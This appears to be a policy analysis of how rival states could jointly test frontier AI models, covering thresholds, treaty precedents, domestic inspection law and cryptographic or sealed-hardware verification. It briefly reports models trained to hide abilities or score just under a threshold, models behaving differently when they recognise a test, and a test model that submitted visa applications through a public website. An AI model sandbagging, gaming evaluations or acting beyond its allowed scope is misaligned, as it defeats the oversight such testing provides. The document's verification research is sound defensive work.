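If the two rivals must agree unanimously, as the founding members must in MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, each will veto the other's preferred proposal. Both would gain from a 30% threshold on both tests, but either may hold out for something better, and neither model faces a limit while they argue. The outcome is worse if each state values having its own model held back at −4. Holding back both models is then worth −1 to each state, so they will agree to set no thresholds.

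A board vote would settle the dispute over thresholds, but the losing state could still leave the agreement. On a board with A, B and five other states, A needs the votes of three of the five to get the thresholds it wants. B would then get −2, compared with 0 if it left. If B did leave, the body could no longer test B's models and would lose half its purpose.

The body's secretariat could decide alone, and would probably choose 30% for both tests because anything else would be hard to defend. Deciding this way would be quick, but the two states would then fight over who runs the secretariat. An expert committee could give better reasons for its choice. Experts can say how much damage a given attack would do, but they have no special authority on how much risk people should accept, and the states would also fight over who is appointed.

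Alternatively, each rival could contribute tests, with thresholds, that apply to both. If B adds the network test at 30% and A adds the machinery test at 30%, both models are held back without either state having to persuade the other. This arrangement disadvantages whichever state is ahead. If B's models were behind on everything, B could set each threshold just above its own score and hold A to B's level. The leader, at present the United States, would be foolish to accept that without limits, such as a fixed number of tests for each state and an expert committee's approval of each threshold. More tests would also mean more false alarms.

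The best rule for thresholds is probably a default, in which an expert committee sets provisional thresholds that apply until both rivals agree on others. If the committee chooses 30% for both tests, A gains nothing by refusing to negotiate, because the thresholds stay in force. No other outcome in the table is better for both states, so they have no reason to renegotiate. However, both have to accept limits they did not choose. The rule also can't protect anyone else if both rivals prefer no limits, as in the version with −4, because they could agree to abolish the thresholds.

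#### Tests the other side has not seen

If rivals contribute tests, each could keep its tests secret until the body uses them. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research showing that people can train a model to hide a particular ability or aim for a particular score. A developer that knew the test and the threshold could therefore try to train its model to score just below the threshold.

But if state B writes a secret test for state A's model, the test has to leave B. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests for weapons-related abilities can expose sensitive national security information to a partner, and that a partner could hide a backdoor in software the two sides build together. B's test would run on the same computers as A's model, so A would want somebody to inspect the test first. The neutral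 body's staff could do that and show A the test after the run, but B could then use each test only once.

Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals are better suited to working together on shared protocols and verification methods. This suggests that A and B should write the scoring rules together and most of the tests separately. A rule about how to count cheating reveals very little. As a precedent, Bucknall and colleagues mention that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

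### Liu Chong's case against a fixed red line

In September 2026, the Chinese analyst Liu Chong proposed that China and the United States agree on a system that adjusts the level of response as the risk changes, rather than start by looking for a single threshold. He thinks AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. Liu works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, by 최, recounts his proposal, which appeared in the South China Morning Post.

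The countries would first need a common language. For example, Liu says they would have to agree on how much independent action by an AI is dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and when growing risk means that developers should slow or stop training. He says this would not require them to share core technology or the contents of their models. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because so many of the best American models are closed.

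Liu does not speak for the government, but his idea fits Chinese practice. Framework 2.0 already has a scheme for sorting and grading AI risks. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) describes it as combining graded approaches with "dynamic mechanisms to update countermeasures".

The main argument for graded thresholds is that less depends on any one result. Suppose a model that succeeds in 10% of attacks triggers a notice to the other state, 30% triggers extra safeguards, and 50% keeps the model off the market. If the testers wrongly place a model at one of the first two levels, its home state has to send an unnecessary notice or add unnecessary safeguards, which it might accept. With a single threshold for banning a model, the same mistake could keep it off the market.

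But a graded scale would be harder to verify than a single threshold. With 200 attempts and one threshold at 30%, scores within a band of about 13 percentage points are too close to the threshold to show reliably which side the model is on. With thresholds at 10%, 30% and 50%, the three bands cover about 35 points, so a dispute about the level is nearly three times as likely if scores are spread evenly. The responses to each level may also be hard to check. B can see whether A's developer has released a model, but it can't easily tell whether the developer has slowed its training by a third.

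Making the response "dynamic" may be the larger difficulty. If officials can adjust the response whenever they think the risk has changed, a state whose model has just reached the top level can argue that the level no longer means what it did. A few fixed levels with automatic responses would keep much of the benefit. Any change to them should apply only to models the body has not yet tested.

### Tests that wear out

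Even a test that both rivals like will need corrections. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. Specialists had written the problems carefully, and an international body would probably not do much better on its first attempt. If each error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% and missed a threshold of 60%.

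Tests also become too easy. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When it was released in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. By early September the best score in its standard setup was 62.7%. A government that set a threshold of 30% in March might have expected models to take years to reach it.

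So the body would need a way to replace a test without reopening the argument about the threshold. The stored reference model that lets testers compare teams could help with this too. If the old threshold was 30%, and a stored model that scored 30% on the old test scores 18% on the new one, the new threshold would be 18%. The two states would need to agree only once on how capable is too capable, and the staff could apply that decision to harder tests. This works only if the two tests measure roughly the same ability. If the new one depends more on, say, stealing passwords, the stored model may be unusually good or bad at it, so the body should compare the results from several stored models.

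### How states changed the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for technical changes of this kind. An ordinary amendment to the treaty fails if any state votes against it, and if it passes, the states that voted for it must then ratify it. But states can change the lists of chemicals, called schedules, without ratification. If a state objects within 90 days of the Executive Council's approval, the change goes to a vote of all the members.

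Nobody used this procedure successfully for more than twenty years. The OPCW's Director-General said that the changes of November 2019 were the first in the history of the list, according to Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. They followed the Salisbury poisoning, whose nerve agent belonged to a family called Novichok that the Soviet Union had developed and the schedules did not include. The changes went through these stages:

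1. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, as OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records.
2. On 14 December the Director-General sent member states his evaluation, according to the text published by the Government of Canada.
3. In January 2019 the 41-member Executive Council approved the proposal by consensus, although Russia reportedly dissociated itself from the decision and called the proposal politically motivated, the Arms Control Association reported.
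4. Russia put forward its own proposal and negotiated with the three sponsors.
5. On 27 November 2019 all the member states adopted the joint proposal and, in OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the Russian one.
6. Both changes took effect 180 days after the Director-General notified the members.

The deal in the fourth stage closely resembles the rule under which each rival adds its own tests. Costanzi Research explains that Russia adopted the joint proposal's wording for the first two parts of its own list and dropped the fifth part. The rest of its list included another Novichok agent and a family of chemicals called carbamates, which the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. The Western states therefore got Soviet inventions onto the final list, and Russia got an American research subject onto it. All of these entries now apply to everyone.

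The outcome was good, but it took 13 months to reach a decision and more than 19 for the changes to take effect. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores took less than half as long as the decision. The delay mattered less for chemicals than it would for AI, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. Adding Novichok agents to the schedules made states declare them and accept inspections, but poisoning someone with one was already illegal. An AI agreement could similarly include a general duty not to release a model that the developer knows to be dangerous, even if no current test covers the danger. That duty would be hard to enforce, but it would give the other state grounds to complain before the tests were updated.

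The body would also need to make small changes much faster than large ones. Its staff could correct a broken task the same day and tell both governments what they changed. They could keep a reserve of tests, already inspected and compared with the stored models, and switch to one as soon as an old test became too easy or leaked. New thresholds could go to the expert committee, and the two rivals would have perhaps 30 days to agree on something else. In an emergency, the head of the body could lower thresholds at once for a limited period, as MIRI's draft treaty allows for training limits. Only changes to the list of dangers would have to wait until both rivals agreed, because agreeing to tests for cyberattacks does not commit a state to tests of what its models write about politics.

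## Legal power to make private developers submit their models

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Even if the United States and China agreed on every test and threshold, OpenAI and DeepSeek could legally refuse to submit their models until their own governments applied the agreement to them.

### From treaty duty to penalty

In the imagined cyberattack test, a neutral body tests a model from state A and reports to A and its rival, B. For that to happen, A would need a chain of five legal links:

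1. **A treaty duty.** A promises B that every frontier model made in A will take the test.
2. **A national statute.** A's legislature requires developers to report and submit these models, and puts a government department in charge.
3. **An order to the developer.** The department tells a particular company which model the testers want and when they will arrive.
4. **Access for foreign officials.** The law lets the body's staff into the building and exempts them from rules that keep foreigners away from sensitive technology.
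5. **A penalty for refusal.** A court can fine the company or order it to comply.

A government can get some cooperation without saying how it will enforce a requirement. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force told developers that reporting security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no explanation of how the government would check compliance or punish companies that didn't report. The same article says Anthropic had told the State Department about a test model that submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. Some companies will evidently report embarrassing incidents, but a rival state would not want to rely on that.

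States differ in how they turn a treaty into domestic law. India's statute on the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the treaty's provisions "the force of law in India". The United States usually needs a separate Act of Congress before it can enforce a treaty against companies, so an AI agreement might have to pass the Senate as a treaty and then both houses as a bill.

The United States took a long time to establish the legal power to inspect private chemical facilities. The U.S. Senate (1997) consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. According to the U.S. Code, Congress passed the implementing statute in October 1998, and President Clinton gave the Commerce Department the power to obtain inspection warrants in June 1999, 26 months after the Senate's vote. With a similar delay for AI, at least one new generation of frontier models would probably be on sale before the first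 compulsory test.

### How foreign inspectors enter an American plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is the closest American precedent for all five links. It lets OPCW inspectors enter private plants even when the owners have broken no law.

The Act requires companies that handle certain chemicals to keep records and file reports. For a routine inspection, the OPCW notifies the State Department, which should notify the company within six hours if possible. The notice names the inspectors and explains why the OPCW chose the site.

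The government must then ask for the company's consent, which the company may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If it does, the government needs a warrant. The type depends on the inspection:

- **For a routine inspection**, the government asks for an administrative warrant. It has to show, for example, that the plant is subject to routine inspection and that the OPCW selected it by the agreed procedure. It does not have to suspect the company of anything. If the government's statement covers the required points, the judge must promptly issue the warrant.
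- **For a challenge inspection**, which another state has requested because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant. The judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that someone has violated the Act.

The routine procedure would suit a rule that every frontier model must pass through the same test before release, since a developer's plan to release a model would trigger the test without any accusation. The challenge procedure would be much harder to use, because if B suspected an American company of hiding a model, B would have to supply evidence good enough for an American judge. The American government would also have to include any appropriate evidence from B in its notice to the company, which might show the company how B had learned about the model.

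A warrant may not be enough for an AI test, because testers need the developer's engineers to load the right model, provide computers and perhaps switch off safeguards. Inspectors can walk around a chemical plant even if its staff barely cooperate. The US statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets federal courts compel any action that the statute or the convention requires. An AI statute would need to give courts the same power and list in detail the help that developers must give.

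Once a company has consented or a judge has issued a warrant, the inspectors enter with an American escort. The U.S. Code requires an FBI agent to accompany each team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. It bars staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from going with them, presumably so that companies don't fear a surprise pollution inspection. The President may also object to any inspector, including one he believes would put the country's economic well-being at risk, and no court can review his decision.

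The inspectors may examine records, equipment and processes relevant to compliance, but not research data unless the convention requires it. A similar exception in an AI law could cover nearly everything testers need to know about an unreleased model. An AI treaty would therefore have to specify which research data the testers may see.

#### Samples that cannot leave the country

When OPCW inspectors visit a company in the United States, the company chooses whether its own staff, the inspectors or someone else takes a chemical sample. No laboratory outside the United States may analyse the sample. Off-site analysis requires two OPCW-approved laboratories, and the United States has exactly two, so both would belong to the state under inspection.

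A similar rule would do less damage to an AI test, because testers from several countries can come to the model. The statute should ban the export of weights but not foreign analysis, and should let testers take their results home.

#### What refusal costs

A company may lawfully withhold consent to an inspection, but wilfully obstructing an authorised one is an offence. The 1998 Act set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and a person who knowingly obstructs an inspection can also go to prison for up to a year.

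The fine would hardly worry a frontier developer, since a year of refusal would cost it about $9.1 million, roughly the annual pay of three of its best-paid engineers. The threat of prison or a court order would probably matter more. The government could enforce a pre-release test more cheaply by making passing it a condition of sale, because the developer would then lose sales for every day it delayed. This does not work for models that the company uses only internally, so the government would still need warrants for those.

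### Secrets and compensation

The Act protects companies' confidential business information. Officials cannot release it under freedom of information law. To disclose it in the national interest, they must normally give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if it objects. Officials and OPCW staff who deliberately leak it can go to prison for up to five years.

If an inspector steals or reveals a secret, the company can sue the US government for compensation, and the government cannot claim immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the State Department pursues diplomatic and other remedies. In court, the company must present a plausible case that the theft or disclosure happened, which the government must then disprove.

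The Act also requires the United States to impose sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector if it has been held liable for what he did. The inspector, his spouse and his young children cannot get American visas. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged a leak faces at least five years of sanctions, although the President may waive them for national security.

This is a good template for an AI statute, but the payouts could be enormous. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion to its developer and each test carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak that destroys that value. The government would in effect insure the developer at an expected cost of $20 million per test. It could afford that, though a single payout would cause a political outcry.

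It might also be hard to prove who leaked. A court must consider, among other factors, whether the technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. If a Chinese developer matched an American model six months after a test, the cause might be a leak or the usual pace of competition.

### The power to say no

The last safeguard in the statute, and the most troublesome for a neutral testing body, lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. Congress gave the President this power in 1998, although in 1984 the United States had shocked other countries by proposing chemical weapons inspections that no state could refuse.

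The convention obliges a state to accept a challenge inspection, though it may shield sensitive equipment from view. A President who denied one outright would therefore probably break the treaty while obeying American law. India's statute also lets its government deny some inspections.

#### The American exception at the IAEA

The United States has an even broader exception in its Additional Protocol, an agreement signed in 1998 that gives the IAEA more information and access than its ordinary inspections do. As a nuclear-armed state, it did not have to accept such inspections, and when it volunteered, it kept the right to exclude activities of "direct national security significance" and any locations or information associated with them.

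A State Department analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), explains that the United States alone decides when to use the exclusion. The country does not have to declare the excluded activity, so the IAEA may never learn that it exists. According to the analysis, the United States is expected to have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some at sites in its civil programme, and the IAEA "knows and accepts" this.

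Congress repeated the exclusion in the statute that implements the protocol, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*. The exclusion also covers environmental sampling at particular locations, such as the swipes that revealed undeclared nuclear work in Iran. Another section bars inspectors who are nationals of states that the US government designates as supporters of terrorism.

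Washington had offered in 1967 to open its civil plants to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. Opening most of the plants was enough for that purpose, since nobody was relying on the IAEA to discover whether the United States had nuclear weapons.

A testing body for rivals has the opposite task, because B wants to know about the very models that A considers important to its security. If each state could exclude any model at will, the agreement would be reciprocal but almost useless. A narrower exclusion might work if it covered only models built solely for a state's armed forces or intelligence agencies, and never one on public sale. The state would have to tell its rival each time it used the exclusion. B would then know that A's military models existed, but nothing else about them.

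### Objections under the US Constitution

An American developer could challenge compulsory testing in court on at least two grounds.

A developer could argue that the test is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, but that the warrant can rest on a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect, without evidence against the owner. Warrants for routine inspections of chemical plants follow the same approach, and a rule that covers every model above a fixed size should meet that standard fairly easily. Surprise inspections requested by a rival state would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, which is probably why Congress required probable cause for challenge inspections.

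The developer could also argue that the government is taking its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under that amendment, but that a company has no claim if it submits data to get a pesticide approved and knew beforehand how the government might use the data. A government could try to apply the same approach to AI by approving a model for sale only if its developer agrees to the test.

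The Court limited that reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which farmers challenged a requirement to set aside part of their raisin crop for the government. It held that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can trade for property, and noted that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. The legal case for AI testing would therefore depend partly on persuading judges that frontier models are dangerous in the way pesticides are. Judges should readily accept this of a model that can take over a company's network, but a developer would dispute the evidence that its model can do so, and the testers could not provide that evidence before the first test.

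Compensating developers is the safer answer. The Constitution allows the government to take property for public use if it pays, and the chemical weapons statute already sets out how to claim compensation. That statute also forbids officials to make companies waive their constitutional rights in return for a government contract or benefit. Congress could leave that clause out of an AI statute to give the government more leverage over developers, but doing so would invite more lawsuits.

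These objections would be a bigger obstacle in the United States than in China, because an American developer could ask a court to suspend a test while it sued, whereas a Chinese developer would have little chance of stopping a test that Beijing wanted. China might therefore get its companies to submit models more quickly, but the United States would have fewer public records to confirm that they had.

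### What governments can compel today

No state has passed a law that makes developers admit testers from an international AI body. Some existing rules come closer than others:

| Rule | Can it force a test? | Could a foreign or international tester take part? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, if the Commission appoints the testers |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Unlikely, because the standard is classified |
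| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Perhaps, as a company's outside auditor |
| Developers' pledges to host embedded evaluators | No | Yes, if the developer invites them and Washington allows it |
| Illinois audit law, from 2028 | It requires audits, which may not include testing a model | Perhaps as auditors, but Illinois cannot sign a treaty |
| China's rules on generative AI | Yes, for many public services | Not without Beijing's approval |

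#### The European Commission's experts

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to punish refusal with a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a far more serious threat to a large company than $25,000 a day.

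The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate models. They must be competent and independent of AI developers, but Article 92 does not mention their nationality, so the Commission could probably appoint people from an international testing body. Another article allows it to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. The EU could therefore provide the legal basis for a modest neutral test, but it would need one of the reasons listed in its own law to evaluate each model, and these do not include reassuring the US or Chinese government.

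The larger gap is that the power depends on the European market. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before release, and a developer can avoid it by not offering a model in Europe. The Commission also cannot override a developer's home state. If the US government barred an American company from giving foreigners access to a model sold in Europe, the company might have to choose between a European fine and an American penalty.

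#### Voluntary testing in the United States

In January 2024 the US government began requiring some AI developers to report safety test results before release (Axios, *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, 2024). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct companies for national defence. The government would not name the companies, and it required them to send results rather than admit testers. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the programme in January 2025. A testing agreement that rested on such an order could end just as quickly.

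The executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory approval of models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard for cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with the right expertise can catch the agency's errors. It recommends that federally funded research centres assess the models and that officials with security clearance still make the final decision. That would be an improvement within the United States, but China would still see American research centres advising an American intelligence agency.

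The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. That month, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting outside testers who work inside the company, known as embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. A developer could invite an international team on the same terms but could later withdraw the invitation. The team might also need a licence, because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if nothing leaves the building.

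The Decoder reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The article suggests that the proposal reflects business interests as well as real safety concerns, since large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones. Even so, such a law would provide two of the missing legal elements, the statute and the order to the developer. Congress could later amend it to give foreign officials access, which would be easier than starting from scratch.

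#### Assessment before release in China

Under interim rules in force since August 2023, China requires a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers the main chatbots. The company must also file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can inspect the service, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms to them and provide technical help.

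In 2024, China's AI standards committee issued guidance telling developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, including threats to the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions. The developer may run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The assessment would not show whether a model can take over a company network.

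The rules do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could lawfully keep a dangerous model without this assessment. They also do not give foreign or international testers a right of entry. But Chinese regulators are already used to demanding information from developers before release, so the legal work would probably be easier than in the United States, though the political decision to let foreigners see the results would be just as hard.

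### How Washington shut out British testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to test it. Anthropic had never left the institute out of such tests before. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

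Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, ITPro reports, citing Politico. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's recent testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

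The US government soon withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly confirmed that the institute would again test leading models before release. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

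Nobody reported a court order or new law that either stopped the tests or allowed them to resume. The developers had long-standing arrangements with the institute and apparently did not want to end them, yet a request from their home state was enough to interrupt the tests. Britain is one of the closest allies of the United States, and it still needed a minister to lobby for renewed access. A testing body that reported to Beijing could expect much more resistance.

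The UN evaluation unit that Accascina proposes would have the same weakness. To be safer, a neutral body would need a statutory right of access in the home state, with a short list of grounds for refusal. A President could still invoke one of those grounds, but he would have to do so formally and in his own name, rather than by telephoning the developer.

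## Whether cryptography and sealed hardware could replace the neutral tester

The White House could interrupt Britain's tests with a single request because the British testers needed access to the models. If a developer could prove a test result to people without access to its model, rival states might not need a neutral tester. Lawfare describes how this could work under a US–China treaty. One side would run agreed code on its private data and share only the result, in a form that lets the other side verify that the agreed code ran on the right data.

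### Trust in an institution and trust in a proof

When B accepts a verdict from a neutral body, it relies on the staff to be honest and competent. A mathematical proof does not require that kind of trust, because B can check it with its own software even if A's developer produced it, and a false proof will almost certainly fail. A sealed computer falls in between, because B can check its signature mathematically but has to trust the company that made the chip.

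According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The neutral body's staff could stand beside the server and still not know whether the developer had loaded the right model, so even they would probably want some cryptography or sealed hardware.

### A test inside a sealed computer

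Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how a developer and an auditor who distrust each other could use one. For the imagined cyberattack test of a model from A, the procedure would be roughly this:

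1. A and B agree on the software that will control the sealed environment, and both inspect its code.
2. The environment starts. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that nobody can extract. Both sides check the signature to confirm that the agreed software is running.
3. The environment publishes an encryption key. A's developer uses it to encrypt the model, B uses it to encrypt the test, and both upload their files.
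4. The software decrypts the files inside the environment and runs the test.
5. The environment releases a single result, such as "84 successes in 200 attempts", and a signed statement that ties this result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. Then it shuts down.

B never gets the weights, and A never sees the questions. If the developer later serves the model from a similar environment, customers can also check that they are using the tested version.

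B might try to write a test that leaks the model's weights, but it could extract very little if the environment releases only a count, such as a score out of 200. That score has 201 possible values, so it carries less than 8 bits of information. Even a small model, with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, contains 32 billion bits, so B would need about 4 billion tests to extract it.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with a model of that size, Llama 3.1, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. Their sealed environment could use only ordinary processors, not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models, so the model processed 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for an uncompressed version on a GPU. The paper puts the extra cost at 21.7 times, but this seems to be the figure for ordinary processors without the sealed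 environment. Its listed prices are $5.80 per 100,000 tokens inside the environment and $0.12 on the GPU, which is about 48 times less. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

The compressed model also scored lower on a test of general knowledge, answering 51.4% of the questions correctly inside the environment, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Compression was probably only part of the reason, but a gap that size could put a dangerous model below a threshold.

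Other trials used GPUs. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial in which staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute ran an open model, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own, on a sealed Nvidia H100 chip. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with one of its Gemini models. The trial hid the weights from the evaluators and the test prompts from Google. Singapore's AI safety institute and the benchmarking group MLCommons supplied unpublished prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

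This trial is the closest anyone has come to the test rivals would need, and it suggests that cost is no longer the main obstacle for tests made up of typed prompts. But it ran in Google's own cloud, among organisations willing to work together, and Beijing would want to know much more about the computers.

A cyberattack test would be harder to seal than a list of prompts, because the environment would have to contain the simulated company network as well. It would also be harder to debug, because a sealed environment would not release the transcripts.

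### What a zero-knowledge proof would add

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. With such a proof, B would not have to trust the maker of A's chips. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose a version for testing language models:

1. The auditor states what it will measure and which results it would accept.
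2. The developer sends a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them.
3. Only then does the auditor reveal the test material, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit it.
4. The developer runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produce the claimed score.
5. The auditor's computer checks the proof.

The auditor can check the calculation at random points instead of repeating all of it. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so an auditor who compares them at one position chosen at random from a million has at most a one-in-a-million chance of mistaking them for the same line. The proof turns the model's calculation into polynomials, the equations of more complicated curves. Two different curves can meet more often than two lines, but the auditor chooses from so many positions that it is extremely unlikely to pick one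 where they meet.

Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof covering 512 tokens would take 131 seconds to produce for a model with 13 billion weights, and that the auditor could check it in less than half a second. They added up the times of separate operations on artificial data to get these figures, so nobody has yet timed the full procedure. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites an earlier system that needed close to 15 minutes for one pass through a model of the same size.

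*Sable* (2026) reports a complete run on a model with 64 layers, which took 92 seconds for an input of about 4,000 tokens. The first run on a new machine took 1,530 seconds, mostly to prepare the software. The system can currently prove that a model produced an answer, but its developers have not yet built the part that would keep the weights secret, which a rival's developer would demand.

Cryptographic proofs are still far too slow for long cyberattack tests. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that a leading proof system handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine. At that speed, proving one full-length attempt would take 1.1 to 2.2 years, and proving 200 would take 220 to 440 machine-years. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates the technique as needing more research and development.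 *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, is more hopeful, calling proofs fast enough to keep up with frontier models an "increasingly plausible prospect" in the coming years.

The version that Liang and colleagues propose has two other problems that greater speed would not solve. The auditor has to know the model's architecture, which developers of closed models often keep secret. The developer also sees the test material after committing to its weights, so B could use each question only once. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly. For a test that draws on classified knowledge of weapons, B might prefer the sealed computer despite its doubts about the chip.

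### Who built the hardware

In June 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* listed four ways to check what AI developers do: audits by people, software that keeps records that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports on its own use, and protection for whistleblowers. The brief describes hardware as especially attractive where a third party that everyone trusts is hard to find, which is the best argument for using hardware in place of a neutral tester.

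But it also says that sealed environments are unlikely to keep secrets from every state. Experts disagreed about whether hardware could support checks between states. The most optimistic thought reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

A would own the building that houses the hardware, and sealed environments offer limited protection against skilled people who can take the machine apart. Their makers designed them mainly to protect customers from a cloud company or a hacker. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that reports from hardware in a data centre controlled by an adversary state are probably not enough on their own.

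The two states would also have to choose a chip. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the UN brief says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. China would have reason to suspect a hidden back door, just as the IAEA and Russia might have suspected each other's plutonium detectors. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that rivals will probably never agree on a chip they both trust, and would do better to rely on physical inspection and on monitoring the data that passes in and out.

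Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers. A and B could use one American and one Chinese system and compare the results. Suppose each system has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. Faking both results would require compromising both systems, and the chance of that is 0.25%. But a leak from either system would expose the model, and the chance that at least one is compromised is nearly 10%. A's developer would probably refuse to load its weights onto B's system.

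The UN brief's other suggestion is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. This seems more promising, because each side could inspect the equipment before installation and watch it afterwards. But it would still need an institution to hire the guards, replace broken chips and decide whether a power cut was an accident.

### Dong Ting's case for proof over promises

Relying on technical proof has support in China. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (August 2026) that governments can cooperate on AI safety without first rebuilding trust. Dong points out that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control before they trusted each other. Washington and Beijing could likewise start by building technical tools that reduce the need for trust.

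Dong thinks both governments have grounds for suspicion. Beijing sees American institutions writing the standards for American companies' products, and suspects that terms such as "frontier threshold" also serve to shut out competitors. Safety pledges that no outsider has verified do little to reassure Washington. Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This has been done in small demonstrations, but not for a long test of a frontier model.

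Dong would keep the tester, and calls for repeatable tests "run by third parties". Dong accepts that states will keep arguing about red lines and where the test data come from, and warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The article concludes that checks must be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

### The Safe AI Forum paper and joint research

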